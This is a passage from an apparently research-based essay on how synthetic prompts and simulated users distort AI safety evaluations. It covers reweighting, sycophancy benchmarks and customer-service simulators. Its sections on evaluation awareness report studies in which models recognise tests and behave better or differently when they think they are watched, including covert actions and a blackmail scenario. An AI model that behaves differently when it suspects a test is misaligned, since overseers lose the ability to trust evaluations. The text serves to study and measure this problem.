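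The correction is only as accurate as the team's estimate of the share of each message type in real use. If distressed messages make up 10% of real use but the team believes the figure is 5%, it will report a corrected rate of 2% instead of 3%. A sample of 100 real messages would estimate that share with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Within one standard error, the corrected rate would range from about 2.4% to 3.6%. The team only has to sort these messages by type, not run them through the model or publish them, so a company could release the shares without releasing anybody's conversations.

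Reweighting can't correct for a prompt type that the synthetic set lacks. The Warsaw generator wrote no questions about the academic calendar, so there was no synthetic score to multiply by that topic's 7.5% share. In a safety test, a missing type with a 7.5% share could add anywhere from 0 to 7.5 points to the overall rate. If the other prompts produce a rate of 3%, that uncertainty is larger than the measured rate.

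Types that are too broad cause a less visible error. Suppose half the synthetic distressed messages are direct requests, with a harmful-response rate of 2%, and half are indirect, with a rate of 40%, which gives the 21% in the example. If 90% of real distressed messages are direct, their true rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, and the overall rate is about 1.5%. Reweighting by the two broad types would still give 3%, twice the true figure. Matched pairs would not reveal the error, because the real and synthetic messages would agree whether the pairs were direct or indirect.

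Using narrower types reduces this error but leaves fewer prompts in each. Some methods avoid fixed types and weight each prompt by how common similar prompts are in the target set relative to the original set. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) does this to predict how a model will score on a new programming benchmark from its results on an old one. It trains a separate model on each set of prompts to estimate how likely a prompt is to appear there, and calculates the weights from the two estimates.

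Weighting prompts individually works badly when the synthetic and real sets have little in common. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 synthetic prompts resemble what users write and together get just over half of the total weight. The usual formula for the effective sample size, (Σ weights)² / Σ(weights²), gives about 39, so an estimate from all 1,000 prompts is roughly as precise as one from 39 equally weighted prompts.

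Rankings need correcting less often than rates do. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the results of 15 models on MMLU, a test with 57 subjects, to several mixes of subjects. This changed the scores but not the order of the models. Rankings of closely matched models are less reliable, as the three leaders on security advice show. A team can check its own ranking by recalculating it under several plausible mixes.

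Even correct weights can go out of date, because users may start bringing a new model tasks that the old one could not do, as OpenAI notes about its own forecasts. If a paper reports the rate for each type of prompt and the number of prompts behind it, readers can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. They can do this with Chu and colleagues' results by category for the harmful texts in the main dataset, but not with the check on 184 forum posts.

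## Whether models notice that a prompt is synthetic

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose the rewritten posts about drinking keep the topic, facts and proportions of the real ones, but are all neatly organised and correctly spelled. A model might take them for a test and answer more carefully than it would answer a person, which would make the measured harmful-response rate too low.

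For this to happen, three things must be true:

- something in the synthetic text distinguishes it from real text
- the tested model picks up on the difference
- the model then behaves differently

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for separating whether a model recognises a test, whether it says so and whether it acts on it. Most studies measure only one of these. Kaplan cites Nayan and colleagues (2026), who found that models' abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently.

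### Discrimination tests

In a discrimination test, a judge sees a real item and a synthetic one in random order and picks the one it believes is real. The synthetic text's win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the synthetic item as real. The win rate is 0% if the judge always spots the synthetic item and 50% if it cannot tell the two apart.

A win rate well above 50% means that the judge can distinguish synthetic prompts from real ones but mistakes the synthetic ones for real. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, Leinonen and Denny (2026) found that language models often rated their own short answers to course questions as more human than students' answers. The models were much better at detecting machine-written programs and longer reflective writing. In Chalkidis's study of political prompts, model judges most often ranked real prompts as the most realistic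 when the user wanted information or help with writing, but preferred model-written prompts when the user was sharing an opinion.

A win rate of 50% shows only that one judge can't tell synthetic prompts from real ones. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), people identified machine-written tweets with 61.2% accuracy when an ordinary model wrote them, but only 53.9% when the model had been fine-tuned for the task. The participants expected machine-written tweets to have formal language and proper grammar, which misled them about the fine-tuned model. A trained classifier still did better than the participants.

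### Generators trained on real prompts

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried to make synthetic prompts harder to detect by using real prompts from WildChat to build generators. Each generator received a description of a prompt and wrote a prompt to match. The team used three base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as assistants. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 200,000 pairs of descriptions and real prompts, and DeepSeek V3.1 on 20,000. They gave Llama 3.1 405B a few dozen pairs as examples instead of fine-tuning it. For comparison, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a chat model, to write realistic prompts with and without examples.

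On 100 WildChat prompts that the generators had not seen, the base models' versions were much harder to tell from the originals than Haiku's, even when Haiku had examples. The researchers guess that base models imitate users better because they have no assistant persona, though this may depend on how a chat model was trained. If they are right, many safety datasets come from the wrong kind of model, since teams usually ask a chat model for prompts, as Lalwani and Salam did with Gemini 3 Pro. All the generators did worse on 45 coding prompts from one researcher's work, which were unlike most WildChat prompts.

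The team then gave the Llama 405B generator to Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. They ran ten audits of up to 30 turns on each of five sycophancy scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and Sonnet 4 as the tested model. A Sonnet 4.5 judge compared each audit with 25 WildChat conversations in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. The generator raised the average win rate of the first user message from 23% to 47%, but the win rate of whole audits did not improve.

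The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the generator, it cited unrealistic user behaviour less often, but it still cited the harmful scenarios and the way the conversations escalated. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited harmful content too, but rarely escalation. Harmful content therefore makes real conversations look like tests as well, and researchers can't remove it from a safety study without removing what they want to measure.

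The samples were small, since the 1,250 comparisons reuse the same 50 audits and 25 real conversations. The choice of audits alone gives the 47% a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, and five scenarios about sycophancy are weak evidence about other behaviours. The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in whole audits. The researchers decided that the generator wasn't worth adding to Petri in its current form, and suggested working on the scenarios and the shape of the conversations instead. The win rates reflect only the judge's choices, so they don't show whether Sonnet 4 noticed anything or would have behaved differently.

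Williams and colleagues got closer to real data when they imitated tools instead of users. They replayed coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a language model invent each tool's output. A judge saw the real and simulated endings of each session and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator could consult the original session, the project's code, past tool outputs and read-only network services. The team had improved the judge's instructions over several rounds, so the near-even split isn't just the result of a careless judge.

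### Tests that models recognise easily

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model can recognise traditional safety and capability tests. GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in both the tests and the real conversations, and separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified each complete transcript as a test or real use. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. To forecast misbehaviour, the team has a model answer replayed ChatGPT conversations. When GPT-5.2 did this, the share of transcripts labelled as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real conversations.

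These figures don't show that GPT-5.2 can recognise synthetic prompts. The tests included human-written questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. In its reasoning, the detector mostly cited the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The tests differed from real use in topic, format and purpose, and any of these differences could reveal a test, whoever wrote it.

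Recognising a test when asked is also different from considering the possibility unprompted. On the alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A broader measure, which counts any reasoning about how the model is overseen, reached 76% on one group of tests, compared with 0.12% in real use.

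*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) treats direct questions as an upper bound on evaluation awareness, assuming that the model answers honestly. Twelve models classified 746 transcripts as tests or real conversations. They had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89, where AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. In a discrimination test based on those scores, the test transcript would be picked as the real one 11% to 24% of the time (its win rate).

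The wording of the question made a large difference. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work tasks as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but over 89% when asked where they came from. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can contain a task that somebody needed done.

The responses in a transcript also affect how realistic it looks to a judge. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, every judge rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than real conversations with other models. Which model wrote the responses accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. A team that wants to know whether synthetic prompts look more like tests than real ones do should therefore have the same model answer both sets, or show the judge only the prompts.

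In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for recognition inside the model instead, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In all six open-weight models tested, a probe could distinguish WildChat prompts from prompts in an honesty test better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty test gave no sign that the model had recognized it as a test, and the prompts the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely to make the model comment on being tested.

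Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into English. In a blackmail scenario, the translations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had said nothing like this. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method found signs that the model suspected a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real traffic. The translations are only interpretations, but the difference between these rates suggests that a model's not mentioning a test is weak evidence that it took the prompt as real.

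### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, come closest to a paired check. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 150 pairs of harmful requests, such as one for a forged academic transcript. The requests in each pair differed only in a name, which was plausible in one (Stanford University) and obviously made up in the other (Test University). Both versions were synthetic. The researchers also edited the models' weights to weaken or strengthen the internal activity that accompanied reasoning about tests. The table gives the share of requests each model carried out, with the plausible name first.

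| Model | Unmodified | Awareness weakened | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36% / 70% | 29% / 53% | 56% / 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% / 38% | 42% / 68% | 22% / 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% / 21% | 9% / 15% | 28% / 40% |

All three unmodified models complied far more often when the name was made up. They may have done so because a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist does less harm, rather than because they recognised a test. The edits are better evidence that test awareness affects compliance. Strengthening awareness made QwQ and Distill-Qwen more compliant, while weakening it doubled Qwen3's compliance with the plausible requests. Test-like prompts could therefore make one model look more dangerous than it is and another look safer. However, the edits may also have damaged the models' refusals in other ways, especially as those that weakened awareness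 were up to five times as strong. On two other sets of harmful requests, the edits changed how often the models mentioned tests but had no significant effect on compliance. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that their judge may have missed partial compliance.

Other experiments have also had conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed reasoning about tests, models changed how often they took covert actions. It also reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) did something similar with open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. The studies tested different models and behaviours, so both findings could be right.

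The evidence from Anthropic's own models is mixed. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes the company's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would "generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test. Recognising the test may not be the cause, since the most contrived scenarios could also be the easiest to refuse. But when Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests much more often than earlier models and can largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

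The kind of test a model believes it is facing may explain some of the disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated reasoning that treats a request as a test of ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of limits. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning mentioned ability. If the two kinds of reasoning have large but opposite effects, an average over both could show little effect.

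A model may still behave differently on test-like prompts after researchers remove mentions of tests from its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, which are optional labels in code, more often when a task looked like a test. They then regenerated parts of the main model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned tests. The model still used type hints 7 points more often on test-like tasks, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65 points. Because the researchers trained this behaviour in, the result shows that unspoken recognition can affect behaviour, but not how often it does in ordinary models.

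### Why discrimination tests cannot replace a paired check

A model may treat two versions of a prompt alike even when a judge can easily tell them apart, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the rewordings of the insider trading scenario. It may also treat two versions differently when a judge can only guess which is real, even if it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a man's post about drinking mentions his sleeping pills, and the rewrite leaves them out. Both sound human, but a chatbot may warn him about the combination when it reads the original and reassure him when it reads the rewrite.

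A discrimination test could put an upper bound on the difference in behaviour only if its judge were the best possible one. If such a judge picks the real item from random pairs with probability A, the harmful-response rates for the two kinds of text can differ by at most 2A − 1. A 47% win rate for the synthetic text would then mean A = 0.53 and a bound of 6 percentage points. But actual judges miss some differences between the texts, and if a better judge could reach 0.80, the bound would be 60 points. Even a 6-point bound is too loose for a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time.

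A paired check measures behaviour directly, so it captures any change that occurs because the model recognises the synthetic wording, even if the model doesn't mention it. It can't detect artificiality that both versions share. Chu and colleagues attached the same researcher-written instruction to each forum post and its rewrite, so if that instruction made both look like a test, comparing them would not reveal it.

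For example, suppose a model responds harmfully to 10% of posts that it treats as real use and 4% of those that it treats as a test. In the researchers' setup it treats 90% of real posts and 95% of synthetic ones as tests, perhaps because there is no earlier conversation. The harmful-response rates are then

- real posts: 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 4% = 4.6%
- synthetic posts: 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.3%

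The 0.3-point difference would pass almost any equivalence test. But if in actual use the model treats only 5% of posts as tests, the real rate is 9.7%, more than twice either estimate.

A claim about an effect can fail in the same way. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated evaluation awareness, even in capable models. Suppose a new system prompt lowers the share of synthetic posts that the model treats as tests from 95% to 50% and changes nothing else. The harmful-response rate rises from 4.3% to 7%, and the team reports that the new prompt makes the model less safe. With real users, the prompt would have almost no effect, because the model rarely suspects a test there.

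Rankings can be wrong if some models recognise tests more readily than others. Li and colleagues studied three commercial model families, and in each one the newest model was the best at recognising tests. If recognising a test also makes those models behave better, tests will exaggerate their improvement over older ones.

To check whether its setup is causing such errors, a team can rerun the real posts in their original context, with any earlier messages and the live service's system prompt. If the harmful-response rate stays the same, the setup probably isn't distorting the results. If it changes, the team can run the synthetic posts in that context too and check whether they still match the real ones. This requires chat logs, because forum posts have no original chatbot conversation to restore.

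## Simulated users in conversations of several turns

A conversation is harder to simulate than a single prompt, because each user message after the first depends on the model's replies. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that six beers a night is nothing to worry about, and the chatbot warns him. He might argue, change the subject or leave, and the rest of the conversation depends on which he does. A simulated user could copy his first message closely and still react to the warning differently than he would.

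The alternatives to simulated users also have problems. *KnowSim* (2026) points out that a user with a fixed script can't react to the model, and that live participants are impractical when there are many models to test.

Small differences between real and simulated users accumulate over several turns. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, write the probability of a conversation as the product of the probabilities of its turns. If the tested model is the same on both sides, its own turns normally cancel, which leaves

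P_real(conversation) / P_sim(conversation) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

Here r_t is the probability that a real user would write turn t, given everything before it, divided by the probability that the simulated user would.

Suppose a chatbot gives in only after three objections in a row, and that real users object to each warning 30% of the time and simulated users 20% of the time. The chance of three objections is then 2.7% with real users and 0.8% with simulated ones, so a difference of a factor of 1.5 per turn grows to a factor of more than three over three turns. Errors can also cancel if the simulated user objects too rarely at first and too often later.

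### Pushback when the model disagrees

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) avoided this accumulation by comparing one turn at a time. The study took WildChat conversations in which the assistant either challenged or explicitly endorsed a position the user had stated, and had a simulated user write the next message in place of the real one. This tests the effect claim. The change is in the assistant's stance, and the outcome is whether the user pushes back by doubting or rejecting the reply, or by insisting on their position.

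The main simulator was a GPT model that Huang calls Luna. A second GPT model, Sol 6.1, judged each message without being told who wrote it. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

The stance gap, D, is the simulated user's response to the change in stance minus the real user's:

D = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points

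The 95% interval runs from −17 to −8 points, based on 855 challenges and 922 endorsements. A simulator that pushed back ten points too often in both situations would have a D of zero, because the errors would cancel. Luna's pushback, however, doesn't depend on whether the assistant agrees. If a team used Luna to compare a blunt model with a flattering one, Luna would not give the blunt model the extra pushback it would get from people.

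D depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. Huang had Claude read 40 of Luna's messages of this kind, and about half restated the original position. D is between −8 and −5 points if 30% to 50% of such messages count as pushback, and +3 (interval −2 to +7) if all of them do.

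### Whether the assistant was right

Luna reacted more to errors than to disagreement. Huang split the results by whether a model judged the assistant's position to be correct. The table gives the share of users who pushed back.

| Assistant's reply | Real users | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
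| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Luna's overall difference is zero because two opposite differences cancel out. Luna pushed back 5 points more after challenges than after endorsements when the assistant was right, but 9 points less when the assistant was wrong. For real users, the difference was about 12 points in both cases.

When the assistant wrongly endorses a user's claim, the error is usually in the claim itself, so Luna often argued against the user it was playing. For example, one user claimed that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna objected that the apparent delay comes from the choice of coordinates. Luna corrected the user's claim in 10 of 20 such conversations, and the real users did so in none.

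Huang concludes that in a sycophancy benchmark, a GPT-simulated user applies pressure mainly when the model is wrong. That is slightly too strong for Luna, which objected to correct challenges about as often as people did. But judging from the figures, the assistant was wrong in about 40% of the cases where Luna objected to a challenge, compared with just over a quarter when a real user did. A model that gives way to every objection would therefore be right to do so more often with Luna, and its sycophancy would look less serious.

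Two attempts to fix Luna had different results. In the first, Huang showed Luna what real users had written in similar situations. This brought its overall rate of pushback closer to real users', but it still pushed back as often after endorsements as after challenges.

The second fix was an instruction for Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna then pushed back 12 points more after challenges than after endorsements, close to the 10 points for real users in the same sample. But it still disputed 52.0% of incorrect challenges, down from 53.7%. The improvement came almost entirely from correcting its own position less often. Luna may have been following the instruction about agreement rather than behaving more like a user with limited knowledge.

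### Other simulators, and an inconclusive result

Huang also tested Sol 6.1 on the full set and three Claude models on 200 conversations. Pushback rates are listed first for challenges, then for endorsements. The last two columns are in percentage points, with 95% intervals where the study gives them.

| Simulator | Conversations analysed | Real users | Simulated users | D | D minus Luna's on the same conversations |
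|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 1,777 | 20.5%, 8.2% | 27.1%, 27.1% | −12 (−17 to −8) | |
| Sol 6.1 | 1,808 | 19.7%, 7.9% | 33.8%, 25.6% | −4 (−8 to +1) | +9 (+5 to +12) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 194 | 21.4%, 9.4% | 50.0%, 33.0% | +5 | +14 (+2 to +26) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 195 | 21.2%, 9.4% | 43.4%, 23.6% | +8 | +17 (+5 to +29) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 195 | 21.2%, 9.4% | 13.5%, 7.1% | −5 | +3 (−8 to +15) |

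Sonnet and Opus were more sensitive to stance than Luna, but they pushed back more than twice as often as people did. A study that needs an accurate rate of pushback would have to correct for this, though a study of how users react to disagreement might not.

Haiku's rates look the most human, and its D is not significantly different from zero, but Haiku can't be distinguished from Luna either, so this is not evidence of fidelity. If all the messages are treated as independent, the interval for Haiku's D runs from roughly −18 to +8 points, so Haiku could be as insensitive to stance as Luna or slightly more sensitive than people. Showing that its D is within 5 points of zero would take about 3,000 conversations, even if the true value were zero. Sol's interval is much narrower, but it reaches −8, so it doesn't establish equivalence within 5 points.

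The main result is also limited because Huang did not randomise the assistant's stance and used different procedures to find challenges and endorsements, so the conversations may differ in other ways. In the largest batch from a single procedure, D was −8 points and its interval barely excluded zero. The selected challenges were also unusually clear. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8–10% of real users pushed back.

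The judge, Sol 6.1, is another weakness, because it comes from the same model family as Luna and no human labelled messages under the study's own definition of pushback. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, D was still negative on 100 conversations, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 it was +2 points on a sample of the same size. Luna's different reaction to errors was more robust, appearing under every definition of pushback the study tried.

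### People and their simulated twins

The most favourable evidence for simulated users comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models about several topics, including their emotional wellbeing, and then ranked the models. GPT-4o simulated a twin of each person, using their demographic details, their description of their values and what they had said they wanted from AI. The twins received the same instructions and held their own conversations with the same models.

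A model judge scored the sycophancy of each turn from 1 to 10. In user turns, sycophancy meant excessive praise of the assistant, unwarranted agreement or requests for validation. When a model's reply scored one point higher, the user's next message scored 0.057 points higher on average, for people and twins alike. When ranking the models, both groups preferred longer, more specific and more sycophantic responses, and the strength of these preferences did not differ significantly between them.

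These similar slopes are encouraging for the effect claim, but the differences are only non-significant, and Kirk and colleagues did not test for equivalence. For the effect of the model's sycophancy on the user, the slopes differed by an estimated −0.008 (p = 0.63), which implies a 95% interval of about −0.04 to +0.02. Since the human slope is only 0.057, the twins' reaction could be less than a third as strong as people's. People and twins also started at different levels of sycophancy. About 90% of people scored the minimum, and the average was 1.18 for people and 3.41 for twins.

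The user's influence on the model clearly differed between people and the twins. One extra point of user sycophancy predicted 0.151 points more sycophancy in the model's next reply when the user was a person, but 0.084 points less when the user was a twin. Flattery therefore tended to reinforce itself in human conversations but not in simulated ones. A team using simulated users to study how a chatbot and a user gradually draw each other into agreement could miss the process entirely, even though those users react to each reply about as strongly as people do.

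The twins did no better on relationship-seeking, which means treating the other party as a friend. In human conversations, more relationship-seeking by either side predicted more by the other. The twins' relationship-seeking was high from the start and hardly changed in response to what the model did.

Overall, the twins ranked the four models in the same order as people did, but a twin picked its own person's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. The twins also ranked the model listed first in their instructions as the best in 44.9% of trials, and the model listed last as the best in 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias largely cancelled in the overall ranking, but it would not cancel if a team always listed its new model first.

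The tested models' replies scored 0.41 points higher for sycophancy with twins than with people, so simulated conversations alone would have overstated their sycophancy. The twins rarely raised abortion, immigration or other sensitive subjects, and their conversations about emotional wellbeing were much more alike than people's. Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompting method with an older model, and newer methods may do better.

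### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used survey experiments to test whether making simulated users more realistic also makes their reactions more accurate. The data came from 59,508 people in 62 countries, some of whom had seen one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change. Three small language models predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policy and action to help the environment. Li and Ji measured how close the predictions were to people's actual answers and how accurately they reproduced the effect of each message or exercise.

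The models' individual predictions were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly more than the 23 to 24 points for simple regression models fitted to human data. But their estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the regressions. Across countries, accuracy in predicting answers was barely related to accuracy in estimating effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

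The most realistic prompt, which showed the models answers from similar real respondents, gave the most accurate individual predictions but increased the error in the estimated effects for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the models to reason through a psychological theory instead reduced the error in the effects for eight of the nine combinations, but a team selecting for realism would not consistently have chosen that prompt.

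These were survey answers from older models, so the numbers may not apply to conversations. But the pattern does appear in Huang's study, where real examples corrected how often Luna pushed back but not how it reacted to disagreement. PRISM-X does not contradict the pattern. The twins wrote in a polished style that hardly resembled people's messages, yet some of their reactions were similar to people's.

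### Customer-service tasks with human participants

Two other studies compared simulated users with people over whole conversations. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order or changing a flight. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database. The researchers replaced the simulated customer with people who followed the same instructions. These participants were playing a role, so their messages were not real user prompts.

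In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. For American participants, the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points across these levels (the calibration error). Simulated customers made the hardest tasks look harder than they were and moderately difficult ones look easier.

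Part of this error may come from how the levels were defined. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. Some tasks probably ended up in the hardest group through bad luck, and the agent would have done better on them in another attempt regardless of who played the customer.

That can't easily explain the differences between groups, because all of them had tasks from the same levels. The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% compared with 50.6%). A simulated customer can therefore stand in reasonably well for one group and poorly for another.

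The agent's success rate also depended on the simulator. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference of nearly 9 points could change a comparison between two agents if different teams tested them with different simulators.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 participants, 165 retail and airline tasks and 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People often left out information or became annoyed, while simulated customers provided everything at the start and stayed polite. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

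An index from 0 to 100 combined six measures of behaviour, task success and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when one group of participants was compared with another. Because the index is an average, it can hide a good result on one measure. GPT-4o's calibration error for task success was 9.6 points, not far above the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-4o was therefore a fairly good substitute for measuring how often this agent succeeded at each level of difficulty, even though its communication style was unlike a customer's, scoring 31.5 compared with 87.4 for people.

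Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct the differences by describing them in the simulator's instructions. On 50 tasks, the descriptions made some features of GPT-5 mini's messages more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

Both studies measured task success, not safety, and simulated users may skew safety results in a different direction. A customer who explains everything clearly makes a booking easier to complete, but a simulated user who states every detail of a dangerous plan may make it easier for the model to recognise the danger and refuse. If the simulated user is also unusually agreeable, the model is under less pressure to reverse its refusal. Either habit could make a chatbot look safer than it is, but neither study tested this.

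Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. A safety team could do the same with harmless topics, though asking participants to act out a crisis would be harder to justify.

### Training simulators on real conversations

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with about a thousand real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators based on prompting wrote between 309 and 2,102 words, revealed more about themselves and gave the chatbot more positive feedback. Liu and colleagues warn that such simulated users may make a chatbot look better than it is.

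The seventh simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages and came closer on most measures, including feedback. Its training data and some of the test conversations both came from WildChat, which gave it an advantage. In the customer-service study it did much worse, with an index of 62.0, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the strengths of both kinds. The method trains a model on real users' turns, then rewards it for producing conversations that a second model can't distinguish from real ones. Passing this test wouldn't show that the simulator reacts to a warning as often as people do.

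Training a simulator on real conversations can also hide differences between the old assistant and a new one. Researchers often label each logged conversation by how it ended, for example "the user became frustrated", and train the simulator to reproduce that ending on request. In an example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, an old assistant chose equally often between a recommendation that leads to a purchase 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. A simulator trained on its logs learns that half of all conversations end in a purchase. A new assistant that always makes the better recommendation would succeed 80% of the time with real users, but the purchase rate in simulated conversations would stay at 50%, so the test would miss the 30-point improvement. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest giving the simulator only traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience,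 or updating its state after each turn.

Synthetic training data may give a false impression of progress. In a Stanford project, *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies to Reddit posts and another on about 10,000 real ones. The training score, which measured how closely each model's replies resembled the originals, rose steadily on the synthetic data but hardly moved on the real data. A team that had looked only at the synthetic score would have thought its method was working. Synthetic replies tended to agree or disagree for similar reasons, while real people also mocked the post or discussed how Reddit works. Varied replies are harder to predict individually, so the flat score doesn't prove that the second model learned nothing about people in general.

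Experiments can avoid this problem by reusing messages from real people. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tried simulating people who were working on a task with an AI assistant. Adding 14 examples of real messages raised the similarity in style from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is identical, but the simulated conversations still did not reproduce how the assistant responded when people thought aloud. The researchers instead replayed individual turns from real participants to test how the assistant responded to each kind of message. This avoids inventing a user, but it works for only one turn.
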